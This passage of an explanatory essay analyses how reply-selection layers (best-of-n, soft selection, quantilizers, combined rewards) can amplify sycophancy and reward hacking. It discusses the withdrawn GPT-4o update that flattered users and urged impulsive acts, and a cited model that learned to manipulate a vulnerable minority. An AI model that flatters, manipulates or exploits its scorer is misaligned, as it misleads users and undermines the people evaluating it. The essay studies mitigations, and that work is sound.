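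In this study, one language model applied the same standard in both experiments, but people moved towards the other party when the extension put high-scoring posts at the bottom and away from it when the extension put them at the top. The judge alone therefore didn't determine the direction of the influence. It also didn't remove influence from the feed, because a feed has to put something first, just as a selection layer has to send some reply. X's own ranking had already exposed these people to hostile posts, and the extension replaced that influence with another that most readers would probably consider better.

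Afterwards, 74.2% of participants reported that the extension hadn't affected their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that users basically couldn't notice the reranking and the team had removed nothing from the feeds. Likes, reposts and time on the site didn't change significantly either. An organisation could therefore reverse what such a judge selects for without users objecting or its usual statistics changing noticeably.

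### Who picks the judge?

The restaurant question shows how much the choice of judge matters. Suppose a company considers two honest and competent expert advisers as judges, one who has spent a career protecting people's savings and one who helps people start businesses. Their approval of the four replies, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, might look like this.

| Reply | Cautious adviser | Business adviser | Average | Lower of the two |
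|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Warm | 50 | 56 | 53 | 50 |
| Discouraging | 84 | 20 | 52 | 20 |
| Enthusiastic | 10 | 76 | 43 | 10 |

The layer sends the discouraging reply if the cautious adviser is the only judge, and the enthusiastic one, as the thumbs-up scorer would have, if the business adviser is. When both advisers judge, the balanced reply ranks first, whether the company averages their scores or takes the lower one. The warm reply ranks second because neither adviser objects to it, even though it gives no advice.

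A language-model judge could change this order by marking down hedged writing. The balanced reply gives figures for and against and then asks questions, while the discouraging one argues in a single direction. Suppose a model would score their content 7.5 and 7.0 out of ten. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, hesitant papers scored lower than confident ones by an average of 0.1 points with GPT-5.5, 0.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8 with GLM4.7. A 0.8-point penalty on the balanced reply would put the discouraging one ahead, though the penalty may differ between papers and advice.

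The company that runs the product picks the judge. It writes the raters' guidelines or the model's principles, and it can change them at any time without telling anyone. Organisers of research projects have similar control on a smaller scale. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI invited teams to submit new rankings for social media feeds. The organisers planned to choose up to five for a five-month test on real users, based on scientific merit and technical readiness. That is reasonable for an experiment with volunteers, but a permanent layer in a product that millions of people use for advice needs a better justification for its choice of judges.

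Letting users pick their own judge would answer the complaint about legitimacy, but it would bring back some of the reward for influencing them. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then pick a judge who likes conspiracy theories. If he chose before he started using the product, his choice would have the drawbacks of any fixed record of values.

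A company that keeps the choice for itself could publish the principles and who sits on the panel. It could also let outside researchers run the kind of trial that Piccardi and colleagues ran, with some users assigned to the judge and others to no selection. The trial would have to measure what people believe and how they feel about the subjects they asked about, because the company's engagement figures would not have shown the effect in the feed experiment.

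## Does it help to select less strongly, or partly at random?

A company that can't settle on a judge, or can't wait three years to see which restaurants close, can keep the score it already uses and rely on it less. A thumbs-up scorer that picks from sixty-four candidates has many more chances to select an unusually flattering reply than one that picks from two.

Weaker selection is a remedy for overoptimization, which means selecting so strongly on a proxy that the quality it stands for starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many replies is likely to be one whose score exaggerates its quality.

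That alone doesn't make weaker selection worthwhile. If a score is the sum of quality and influence, which vary independently with the same spread $\sigma$, the best of four candidates gains $0.73\sigma$ of each, as before, and the best of sixteen gains $1.25\sigma$. Going back from sixteen to four reduces quality and influence by the same amount. The case for weaker selection depends on the very highest-scoring replies being worse than the merely high-scoring ones.

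### Ways to weaken selection

Drawing fewer candidates is the simplest way, and it also saves computing time.

With a pass mark, the layer draws $n$ candidates and picks at random among those that score at or above the mark. If the mark is 7, a candidate that scores 9.9 is no more likely to be sent than one that scores 7.1. If none passes, the layer sends a random candidate.

Soft best-of-n keeps an advantage for higher scores but makes it gradual. As *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* defines it, the layer draws $n$ candidates, scores them, and sends candidate $i$ with probability

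$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/\lambda}},$$

where $r_i$ is the candidate's score and $\lambda$ is a temperature that sets how little the scores count. With $\lambda$ near zero this is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large $\lambda$ every candidate is equally likely. If two replies score 0.8 and 0.6, a temperature of 0.1 makes the first 7.4 times as likely as the second, and a temperature of 1 makes it 1.2 times as likely. In a toy example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), a model has three possible replies and writes the best-scoring one 5% of the time. Best-of-n came close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying near the model's usual replies only at about fifty candidates. The soft version could do so with any number, as long as the temperature wasn't too low.

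Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of candidates random. The layer draws a number $n'$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, writes $n'+1$ candidates and sends the best. With $\mu = 3$ it writes four candidates on average, but about 5% of the time it writes only one. A designer can adjust this one setting smoothly, whereas best-of-n can only be adjusted in whole steps and soft best-of-n has two settings to choose.

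The oldest proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. She had in mind AI systems that choose actions, such as one whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, for instance those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. In a selection layer, the ordinary actions are the replies the model would write anyway, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.25$ sends a random reply from the best-scoring quarter of them.

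Commenters on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* describe two ways to build a quantilizer from a language model. The layer can draw, say, sixteen replies and pick at random from the top four. Or it can find the score that marks the top quarter of replies, then draw replies one at a time until one reaches it, which takes four draws on average. The second way is exact, but the layer has to sample many replies to each message to find that score. If it uses one fixed score for every message, the result isn't a quantilizer, because on some messages only one reply in a hundred may reach that score. Drawing until one does makes those replies a hundred times as likely.

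### How much more likely can a bad reply become?

Suppose the model writes a particular reply with probability $p$. Among $n$ candidates it appears $np$ times on average. If the layer picks at random from the top $k$ candidates, each appearance has at most a $1/k$ chance of being the one it sends, so

$$\Pr(\text{sent}) \le \frac{np}{k}.$$

For best-of-n, $k = 1$, so no reply becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was before selection. For a quantilizer, $k = qn$, so the limit is $1/q$. The limit is $n$ for soft best-of-n and $\mu+1$ for best-of-Poisson.

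The limit on probability is also a limit on harm. Let $c(y)$ be the harm that reply $y$ does, which can't be negative and which nobody has to measure. Since a quantilizer sends each reply at most $1/q$ times as often as the model writes it, adding up over all replies gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[c].$$

Picking from the top tenth therefore does at most ten times the harm of sending the model's replies without selection, and picking from the top hundredth does at most a hundred times the harm. Taylor also proved that no other method reaches a higher average score under the same limit on harm.

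In this invented example, 1% of the model's replies are manipulative, and the scorer ranks them above all the others. A reply's quality equals its score percentile, except that a manipulative reply loses 100 points (mild harm) or 500 points (severe harm).

| Method | Manipulative replies sent | Average score percentile | Average quality, mild harm | Average quality, severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
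| One reply, no selection | 1% | 50.0 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Best-of-4 | 3.9% | 80.0 | 76.1 | 60.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 14.9% | 94.1 | 79.3 | 19.8 |
| Best-of-64 | 47.4% | 98.5 | 51.0 | −138.7 |
| Best-of-Poisson, $\mu = 3$ | 3.9% | 77.2 | 73.3 | 57.6 |
| Soft best-of-n, $\lambda = 0.255$, very many candidates | 3.9% | 76.5 | 72.6 | 56.9 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.25$ | 4% | 87.5 | 83.5 | 67.5 |

Four of the methods send a manipulative reply about 4% of the time, and the quantilizer has the highest average score of the four. It never sends a reply from the bottom half, while best-of-4 does so 6% of the time, when all four candidates are poor. The other two score lower because their designers aimed to minimize the average drift of the whole distribution from the model's own.

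One forum commenter suggests skipping the very top and picking from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. In this example that would send no manipulative replies. But it requires knowing where on the scale the bad replies fall, and another commenter expects the lower band will usually contain some too.

Weaker selection also limits how often rare, excellent replies are sent. Suppose a user asks for a program, the model writes a correct one 5% of the time, and the scorer runs tests that no wrong program can pass. Best-of-16 then sends a correct program 56% of the time, best-of-4 only 19%, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.25$ only 20%. When bad replies can't score well, weakening selection only does harm, so a company would want to select strongly on code and weakly on advice about friends and savings.

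*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that the guarantee is useful when the score can overstate how good something is but can't understate it by much. If a score badly understates some replies, as a thumbs-up scorer might with the balanced reply about the restaurant, the best guarantee comes from either not selecting at all or selecting as hard as possible. Carey also trained agents on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring demonstrations, beat the maximising agents in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse in the other two. For a selection layer,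 plain imitation would mean sending the first reply the model writes.

### Where quality turns down

In the table, quality peaks at nine or ten candidates under mild harm and at four under severe harm. Khalaf and colleagues prove more generally that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

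They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose replies are bad in the bottom half of the score range, good from the 50th to the 90th percentile, bad again up to the 99th, and good in the top 1%. The chance that best-of-n sends a good reply is then 41% with one candidate, 63% with four, 29% with twenty-four and 92% with 256, so it changes direction twice. The result does hold for best-of-n if average quality changes direction at most once as the score goes up. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by a different route. It shows that best-of-n with an ideal $n$ can be as good as any method under strict conditions, but that a large $n$ provably favours replies that exploit the scorer's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

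To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm called HedgeTune.

1. The company collects a sample of replies and gives each one two scores, the everyday one and an expensive one that it trusts as true quality.
2. It converts the everyday scores to percentiles $u$.
3. The algorithm searches for the strength at which a little more selection no longer raises average true quality $r_t$.

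For soft best-of-n, the third step comes down to finding the temperature at which

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_t(u),\, u) = 0$$

among the replies the layer sends. In words, the designer keeps lowering the temperature until, among those replies, a higher score no longer goes with higher quality.

The expensive, trusted score is necessary because stronger selection always raises the average everyday score, even after quality has peaked. In the table, every reply has the same everyday score under mild and severe harm, yet the best number of candidates differs by more than a factor of two. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language-model judge as the trusted score, which brings back the problems of outside judges. If the company also used thumbs-ups as the trusted score, the algorithm would make selection as strong as possible.

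But tuning the strength of selection needs much less trusted data than scoring replies does. A wellbeing survey is useless for ranking single replies, though a company might well be able to run one to decide whether to select from one, two, four or eight candidates. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations takes 39,200 people per group, or about 157,000 users across the four groups.

Khalaf and colleagues' experiments used reranking, not training, with small and now old models. In the first, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 replies to a single prompt. The researchers set the everyday score equal to the true one except among the highest-scoring replies, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it only for the top 5%, soft best-of-n at its best temperature beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10%, starting at around fifty candidates. In the second, they used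 an established reward model as the measure of true quality and trained much smaller scorers on its judgements, in some runs with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between people. Quality rose and then fell in some runs, and a well-chosen selection strength prevented the fall. When a scorer was at odds with true quality throughout, it was best not to select at all. Neither experiment involved users, so the replies could not influence the true score.

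### Penalising unfamiliar replies

A scorer is least reliable on replies unlike those it learned from, and a large set of candidates is more likely to contain one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity. They train a small network to reproduce the scorer's internal features on the model's typical replies. On an unusual reply the small network's prediction is further off, so its error $\alpha(x,y)$ serves as a measure of how far to distrust the score. The layer then picks the reply with the highest

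$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ here sets the size of the penalty.

They tested this by reranking answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, on sets of reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy under plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512. On a harder set, BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% under plain best-of-n and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the scorer and sending the most typical answer did best there, at 22.1% with 512 candidates, so the scorer was doing more harm than good on those problems.

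In maths, a typical answer is a fair sign that the scorer's judgement applies, but in personal advice, penalising atypical replies could favour the wrong ones. A chat model's most typical reply about a friend's restaurant is probably encouraging, so the penalty would not lower the enthusiastic reply's score and might well lower a blunt one's.

### A robot with a faulty checker

The most detailed recent test of soft selection comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model controlling a simulated robot arm proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A checker predicted what each would do and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. The researchers left the model unchanged and added known errors to the checker, such as noise of about ten centimetres in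 the positions of objects.

Across 60 tasks, choosing from 75 candidates instead of one raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty checkers and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Strong selection on a flawed score therefore helped on average, but it did harm in some tasks. When the checker overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, safe completion in a group of tasks near simulated human hands fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked these examples because they showed the effect clearly.

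In a separate analysis, the layer could choose only actions that the checker rated safe. It still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates. No filter based on the checker's ratings could have caught these actions, because the checker had rated them safe. A claim checker or a judge with a veto has the same weakness when it screens advice, and drawing more candidates makes the problem worse.

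Soft best-of-n helped a little. Each row below uses a selection strength that did well for that kind of error, but a company wouldn't know in advance which strength would do well.

| Checker's error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
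| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having a checker, and no single strength was best for every error. Khattar and colleagues call softer selection a modest remedy. It probably worked because the errors were partly haphazard, so spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions diluted them. A thumbs-up scorer consistently gives flattery higher scores, so the second- and third-ranked replies may flatter too.

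### The direction of selection stays the same

The four replies about the restaurant show this. Suppose a thumbs-up scorer gives the enthusiastic reply 0.9, the warm one 0.8, the balanced one 0.6 and the discouraging one 0.3. The table shows how often each method sends each reply. The last column uses each reply's chance of leading the user to invest everything, taken from the earlier hindsight example. All the numbers are invented.

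| Method | Enthusiastic | Warm | Balanced | Discouraging | User invests everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all four | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Random choice from the top half | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Soft best-of-n, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 53% | 32% | 12% | 3% | 38% |
| Best of two, drawn from the four at random | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% | 37% |
| Best-of-Poisson, about two of the four on average | 49% | 26% | 15% | 9% | 35% |
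| Pass mark of 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 30% |
| Random choice from all four | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Every method reduces the chance that the user invests all their savings. Ignoring the score reduces it most, followed by the pass mark. But no method sends the balanced reply more than a third of the time. A layer that selected by simulated outcomes would always send it, and the chance of investing everything would fall to 10%. Relying less on a bad score can only bring the replies closer to what the model writes by default.

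*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested the same point on real models by reranking. The researchers checked, for each prompt, whether a reward model gave higher average scores to replies that agreed with the user's bias. Drawing more candidates made the chosen reply agree more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on prompts where it favoured correcting the user. Weaker selection would therefore have reduced flattery on the first group of prompts but given up useful corrections on the second.

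The size of the first group will depend on the product. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that people preferred somewhat more validating replies on average, though there were many ties and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. A company that selects less strongly everywhere would lose some of that appropriate agreement too.

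The model's replies may also be flattering before any selection takes place. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which eleven models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of cases, the models sided with the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user was on. A limit of four times the usual rate helps when 1% of replies are manipulative, but not when half of them flatter. If the scorer ranks the flattering half first, best-of-4 sends a flattering reply 94% of the time, and the quantilizer with $q = 0.25$ always sends one, because its top quarter is all flattery. Even a layer that chose entirely at random would send a flattering reply half the time.

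### Fifty turns and three models

The limits apply to a single reply, but conversations with assistants often run much longer. If the turns are independent, a 4% chance of a manipulative reply at each turn becomes an 87% chance of at least one over fifty turns. Without selection, the chance is 1% per turn and 39.5% over fifty turns. To keep the fifty-turn chance below 10% with a fourfold limit, the model could write a manipulative reply only about once in 1,900 tries. The turns probably aren't independent, since a model tends to carry on in the tone it has already set. In that case, fewer conversations would contain manipulation, but those that did would contain more of it.

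Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a conversation is much like one. If selection can make each reply at most four times as likely, it can make a particular sequence of ten replies up to $4^{10}$ (about a million) times as likely. The guarantee therefore gives almost no protection against a slow drift in which each reply is only slightly more flattering than the last.

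Users can also undo the restraint themselves, because many chat products have a button that asks for another reply. A user who keeps pressing it until they like the result is doing best-of-n by hand, with their own immediate reaction as the scorer. If the layer picks at random among the four replies about the restaurant, this user has a 68% chance of reaching the enthusiastic one within four tries.

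Retraining is a bigger problem because it compounds the selection. Suppose a company sends users the best of four candidates, fine-tunes the next model on the winners, and keeps the same scorer. If the new model reproduces the winners' distribution exactly, 3.9% of its replies are manipulative before any selection. Choosing the best of four raises that to 14.9%, the same as best-of-16 on the original model. After one more round it is 47.4%, the same as best-of-64, though no layer compared more than four replies. To keep its limit on selection, the company has to train on replies logged before selection, or multiply the limits from all rounds to get the real total.

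## What happens when several targets are combined?

Weaker selection makes a bad score less harmful, but it doesn't add what the score leaves out. Companies therefore seldom rely on one score. A chat product might score each candidate reply for accuracy, safety and likely engagement, and then need a rule for choosing a reply based on all three scores.

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and sends the reply with the highest total.
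- A pass mark removes every reply that scores too low on one measure, then sends whichever remaining reply scores highest on another.
- A strict order of priorities sends the reply that scores highest on the most important measure, and uses the next measure only to break ties.

### The score that varies most

Suppose the layer draws 16 candidates and adds an accuracy score to an engagement score with equal weights. The two scores are independent and normally distributed among the candidates, with a standard deviation of 1 for accuracy and 3 for engagement, perhaps only because the engagement scorer produces larger numbers.

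If accuracy and engagement scores are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+3^2} \approx 3.16$. The best of 16 draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning total is about 5.59 above average. Each score contributes in proportion to its variance, which is 1 for accuracy and 9 for engagement, so accuracy rises by 0.56 and engagement by 5.03. Although the two scores have equal weights, selecting on their sum is nearly the same as selecting on engagement alone.

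| Rule | Gain in accuracy | Gain in engagement | Winner less accurate than the average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.56 | 5.03 | 28% of the time |
| Sum after dividing each score by its spread | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6% |
| Pass mark at average accuracy, then engagement | 0.80 | 4.20 | almost never |
| Strict order, accuracy first | 1.77 | 0 | almost never |

Dividing each score by its spread fixes the sum, and on average it does better on accuracy than this pass mark. But someone has to redo the division whenever a scorer's spread changes. If a new version of the engagement scorer has a spread of 10, the gain in accuracy under the plain sum falls to 0.18 even though the weights are the same, while the gain under the pass mark is still 0.80.

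The effect of the strict order, which looks like the safest option, depends on how finely the first score is measured. Two replies almost never tie on a score with many decimal places, so the other scores have almost no effect. If the accuracy checker only reports pass or fail, many replies tie, so the strict order acts as a pass mark and the other scores decide among the replies that pass.

Developers who train models on several rewards have met the same problem. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning music into code, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), on image generation, both warn that the reward with the highest variance can dominate a sum whatever weights the designer chose. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) rescaled each reward before adding them, but found that weights still failed when one objective was much easier than another, because the model went on improving the easy one.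 In reranking, by contrast, a quality that nearly every candidate already has varies little, so it has almost no influence on the choice.

Rescaling doesn't help when two scores measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the company adds a third score, the chance that the user writes again, which correlates at 0.8 with its engagement score. With all three rescaled and equally weighted, the gain in accuracy drops from 1.25 to 0.82, because the sum now counts engagement almost twice. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, measured this overlap while training a small model to call software tools. With four rewards, it accounted for 57% of the variance of the rescaled sum. They removed the correlation mathematically before adding the rewards. In a maths task where two rewards were nearly identical, this method gave the less important one a negative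 weight, and the model learned to format its answers wrongly.

### Putting a price on harm

A designer can also choose the weight by what it achieves. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, did this for a real selection layer, using best-of-n with two small models. The layer picked the reply with the highest

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y),$$

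where $r$ is a helpfulness score, $c$ a harm score and $\lambda$ the price of harm. They set a limit on average harm and searched for the lowest $\lambda$ that met it on a small set of sample prompts. For the Llama model this was 0.6. With a lower price the layer broke the limit, and with a higher one it gave up helpfulness for nothing.

That is much better than guessing, but the limit holds only on average. If it allows 1% of replies to be harmful, the layer can meet it even when half of its replies to a vulnerable 2% of users are harmful, as long as none of its replies to other users are. Williams and colleagues' model, which learned to target such a minority, could easily have met this limit.

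The two scores also have to measure different things. When Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the replies for helpfulness and for harmlessness, its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for models built to judge each quality separately. A company that asks one language model for both ratings may get two scores that measure mostly the same thing.

Fitting weights to data can produce worse surprises. Khattar and colleagues' robot layer added a safety score to a progress score, and they fitted the two weights to maximise the true reward. When the checker misjudged where objects were, the fitted safety weight was zero, which was probably a reasonable response to a noisy safety score. The robot completed slightly more tasks safely, but its safety violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

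### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known failure of a combined target happened in training, not in a selection layer. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

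*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong in an update to one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

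OpenAI gave no figures for the weights, but adding scores together can weaken the primary signal's influence even if nobody reduces its weight. Selecting the best of 16 on one score raises that score by 1.77 standard deviations. Adding a second, independent score of equal spread and weight reduces the gain in the original to 1.25, and adding a third reduces it to 1.02. Training is a much stronger process than reranking, but a selection layer that adds up its scores dilutes them in the same way.

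Several checks then missed the problem:

- The automated evaluations of behaviour looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, users liked the new model.
- Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone, and the company released the update anyway because the users' signals were positive.

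The A/B test was the weakest of these safeguards because it measured thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had trained the model on thumbs-ups, so a test that counted them was bound to favour the update.

OpenAI's remedies included both kinds of rule. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This changes the weights in the sum and brings in the problems of delayed ratings. In its longer account, OpenAI set a pass mark for whole models, promising to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good.

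### RedNote's gate

RedNote, a Chinese social media app, tried to build something like a pass mark into the reward itself. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained the model that writes answers in the app's AI search. They divided the reward into bottom-line criteria, such as not inventing facts, and behavioural ones, such as putting the main point first. Each criterion gets a score between 0 and 1. The reward is

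$$R = B \cdot U, \qquad B = (t_1\,t_2 \cdots t_m)^{1/m}, \qquad t_i = \frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta},$$

where $s_1,\ldots,s_m$ are the bottom-line scores, $U$ is a weighted average of the behavioural scores, and $\delta = 0.01$ keeps one failed criterion from cutting the reward to zero. A low $B$ shrinks the whole reward, so pleasing the reader is worth less when the facts are wrong.

The gate lowers the score of an answer that fails a bottom-line criterion, but doesn't exclude it. If an answer completely fails one of the nine criteria and passes the other eight perfectly, $B$ is still 0.60. Multiplied by a behavioural score of 0.95, this gives 0.57, which beats an answer that passes all nine perfectly but has a behavioural score of 0.55. A true pass mark would have removed the failing answer. A soft gate is useful in training because a model learns little from a reward that is zero almost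 everywhere, but a selection layer doesn't have that problem.

Even so, the gated version did better than a weighted sum of the same scores. It scored 0.984 against 0.971 for avoiding invented facts and 0.709 against 0.586 for handling retrieved evidence, though it was slightly lower on basic quality, at 0.988 against 0.991. These scores come from the same reward system that trained the model, but human experts also favoured the gated model over the baselines they saw in a blind comparison of answers to 1,000 queries.

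In a live test with 10% of traffic in each group, the share of sessions in which people stayed on the answer for more than five seconds rose by 1.03%, and immediate repeat searches fell by 2.81%. The test compared the new model with the one already in production, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. It also can't distinguish satisfied users from misled ones, since somebody who believes a wrong answer will read it and have no reason to search again. The company relies on a daily human audit to catch serious errors.

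### Meta's social characters

The other system's stated goal was engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a Meta model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Llama 3.1 and trained it to be engaging, safe and steerable. Steerable here means that a character keeps to the personality its creator gave it.

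The team kept these aims separate instead of adding them all up. Safety classifiers rejected unsafe messages and replies outright. The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared replies for how engaging they were and, in separate sessions, flagged and rewrote replies that broke character. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or click thumbs-up had a smaller role. They helped rank candidate replies for the training data, and the team kept the best candidate only if it scored above a threshold.

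The team had considered rewarding those user signals directly but decided against it. People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, as Meta had also found in an earlier experiment with heart emojis. They seldom click it for a clarifying question, so a scorer trained on these clicks would give a lower score to the balanced reply about the restaurant, which ends with three such questions.

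Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and, among those who used them at all, 19.4% in how much they used them. The share of replies that broke character fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth.

The twelfth version failed, and usage among active users fell by 2.9%. A reward model fitted to public conversations had scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one fitted to internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, which limits how strongly it selects. Having two scores from different data was useful here because they could differ, and a weighted sum would have hidden the difference.

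Qualities outside the main reward declined. Although the team had mixed in some of the original training data to protect skills such as maths, the seventh version scored 50.5% on a set of hard maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the model it started from. The drop in maths hardly matters in a role-playing app. But the reported results don't cover users' beliefs or wellbeing, and a week of engagement figures wouldn't show a decline in those.

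### What a pass mark stops, and what it lets through

In a weighted sum, a high enough engagement score can make up for any amount of inaccuracy. A pass mark for accuracy prevents this by rejecting any reply that scores below it, however much users would like it. Khattar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an accepted unsafe choice, the checker rates an action as dangerous, but the layer chooses it anyway because it scores so well on progress. This can happen even with a perfect checker, and a pass mark for safety prevents it. In a missed unsafe choice, the checker rates a dangerous action as safe, so a pass mark lets it through.

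The robot experiments showed that more candidates lead to more missed choices, but with few candidates, none may pass. With five candidates, the robot's checker rejected all of them at 268 decisions, while with fifty, at least one always passed. Using several pass marks at once makes this worse. If half of all replies pass each of four independent marks, only one in sixteen passes all four, and a layer with 16 candidates finds none 36% of the time. The assistant then has to generate more candidates, send a plain reply or admit that it has no good answer. If it sends the most engaging candidate instead, the marks have achieved little in the conversations where they were needed.

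Someone also has to choose the threshold a reply must meet. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often look for an option that is good enough on most counts and the best on one. In a test with a harmlessness score running from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged about 90% of the replies scoring above −12 to be harmless. That makes −12 a sensible threshold, but about one in ten of the replies that pass would still be harmful, and the choice of −12 is only as reliable as GPT-4's judgement.

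The result for the restaurant replies depends heavily on where the mark is set. The comparison uses the lower of the two advisers' approval scores from the earlier example and the predicted thumbs-up score, both on a 0–100 scale. All the numbers are invented.

| Reply | Lower adviser approval | Predicted thumbs-up | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Warm | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Enthusiastic | 10 | 90 | 100 |
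| Discouraging | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The balanced and warm replies have the same total score, so the smallest change in the weights determines which one is selected. Requiring a score of at least 40 from the advisers removes the enthusiastic and discouraging replies. Of those left, the warm reply has the highest thumbs-up score, so it is selected even though it barely passes and contains no advice. Raising the pass mark to 60 leaves only the balanced reply.

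Swapping the two scores works better. If the layer removes replies with a predicted thumbs-up below 50 and sends whichever remaining reply the advisers like best, the balanced reply wins by 20 points. This also makes better use of the clicks, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out. But the cutoff has to be low, because the user who suspects the neighbours of spying will probably dislike every reply that doesn't agree, and a cutoff of 50 could remove all the honest ones.

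### A random reply as the baseline

Whatever the combination, the company can find out how its layer affects people by switching off the ranking in a small share of conversations, say 1%. In those, the layer draws its candidates as usual, removes any that fail the safety marks, and sends one of the rest at random. Conversations with and without ranking get replies from the same model, so any systematic difference between them comes from the ranking. Chai's retention experiment had a control group with no scorer, but Chai measured only how long people talked and whether they came back.

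To measure beliefs, the company could ask a sample of users in both groups how likely they think the restaurant is to survive, and compare their answers with the evidence. Measuring regret takes longer, and the company should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a group, as RedNote did in its A/B test. If the same user gets random replies on Monday and selected ones on Tuesday, the company can't tell what effect either had a month later.

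The random group can be small. When the other group is far larger, detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 19,600 people in the random group, or about 1% of two million users.

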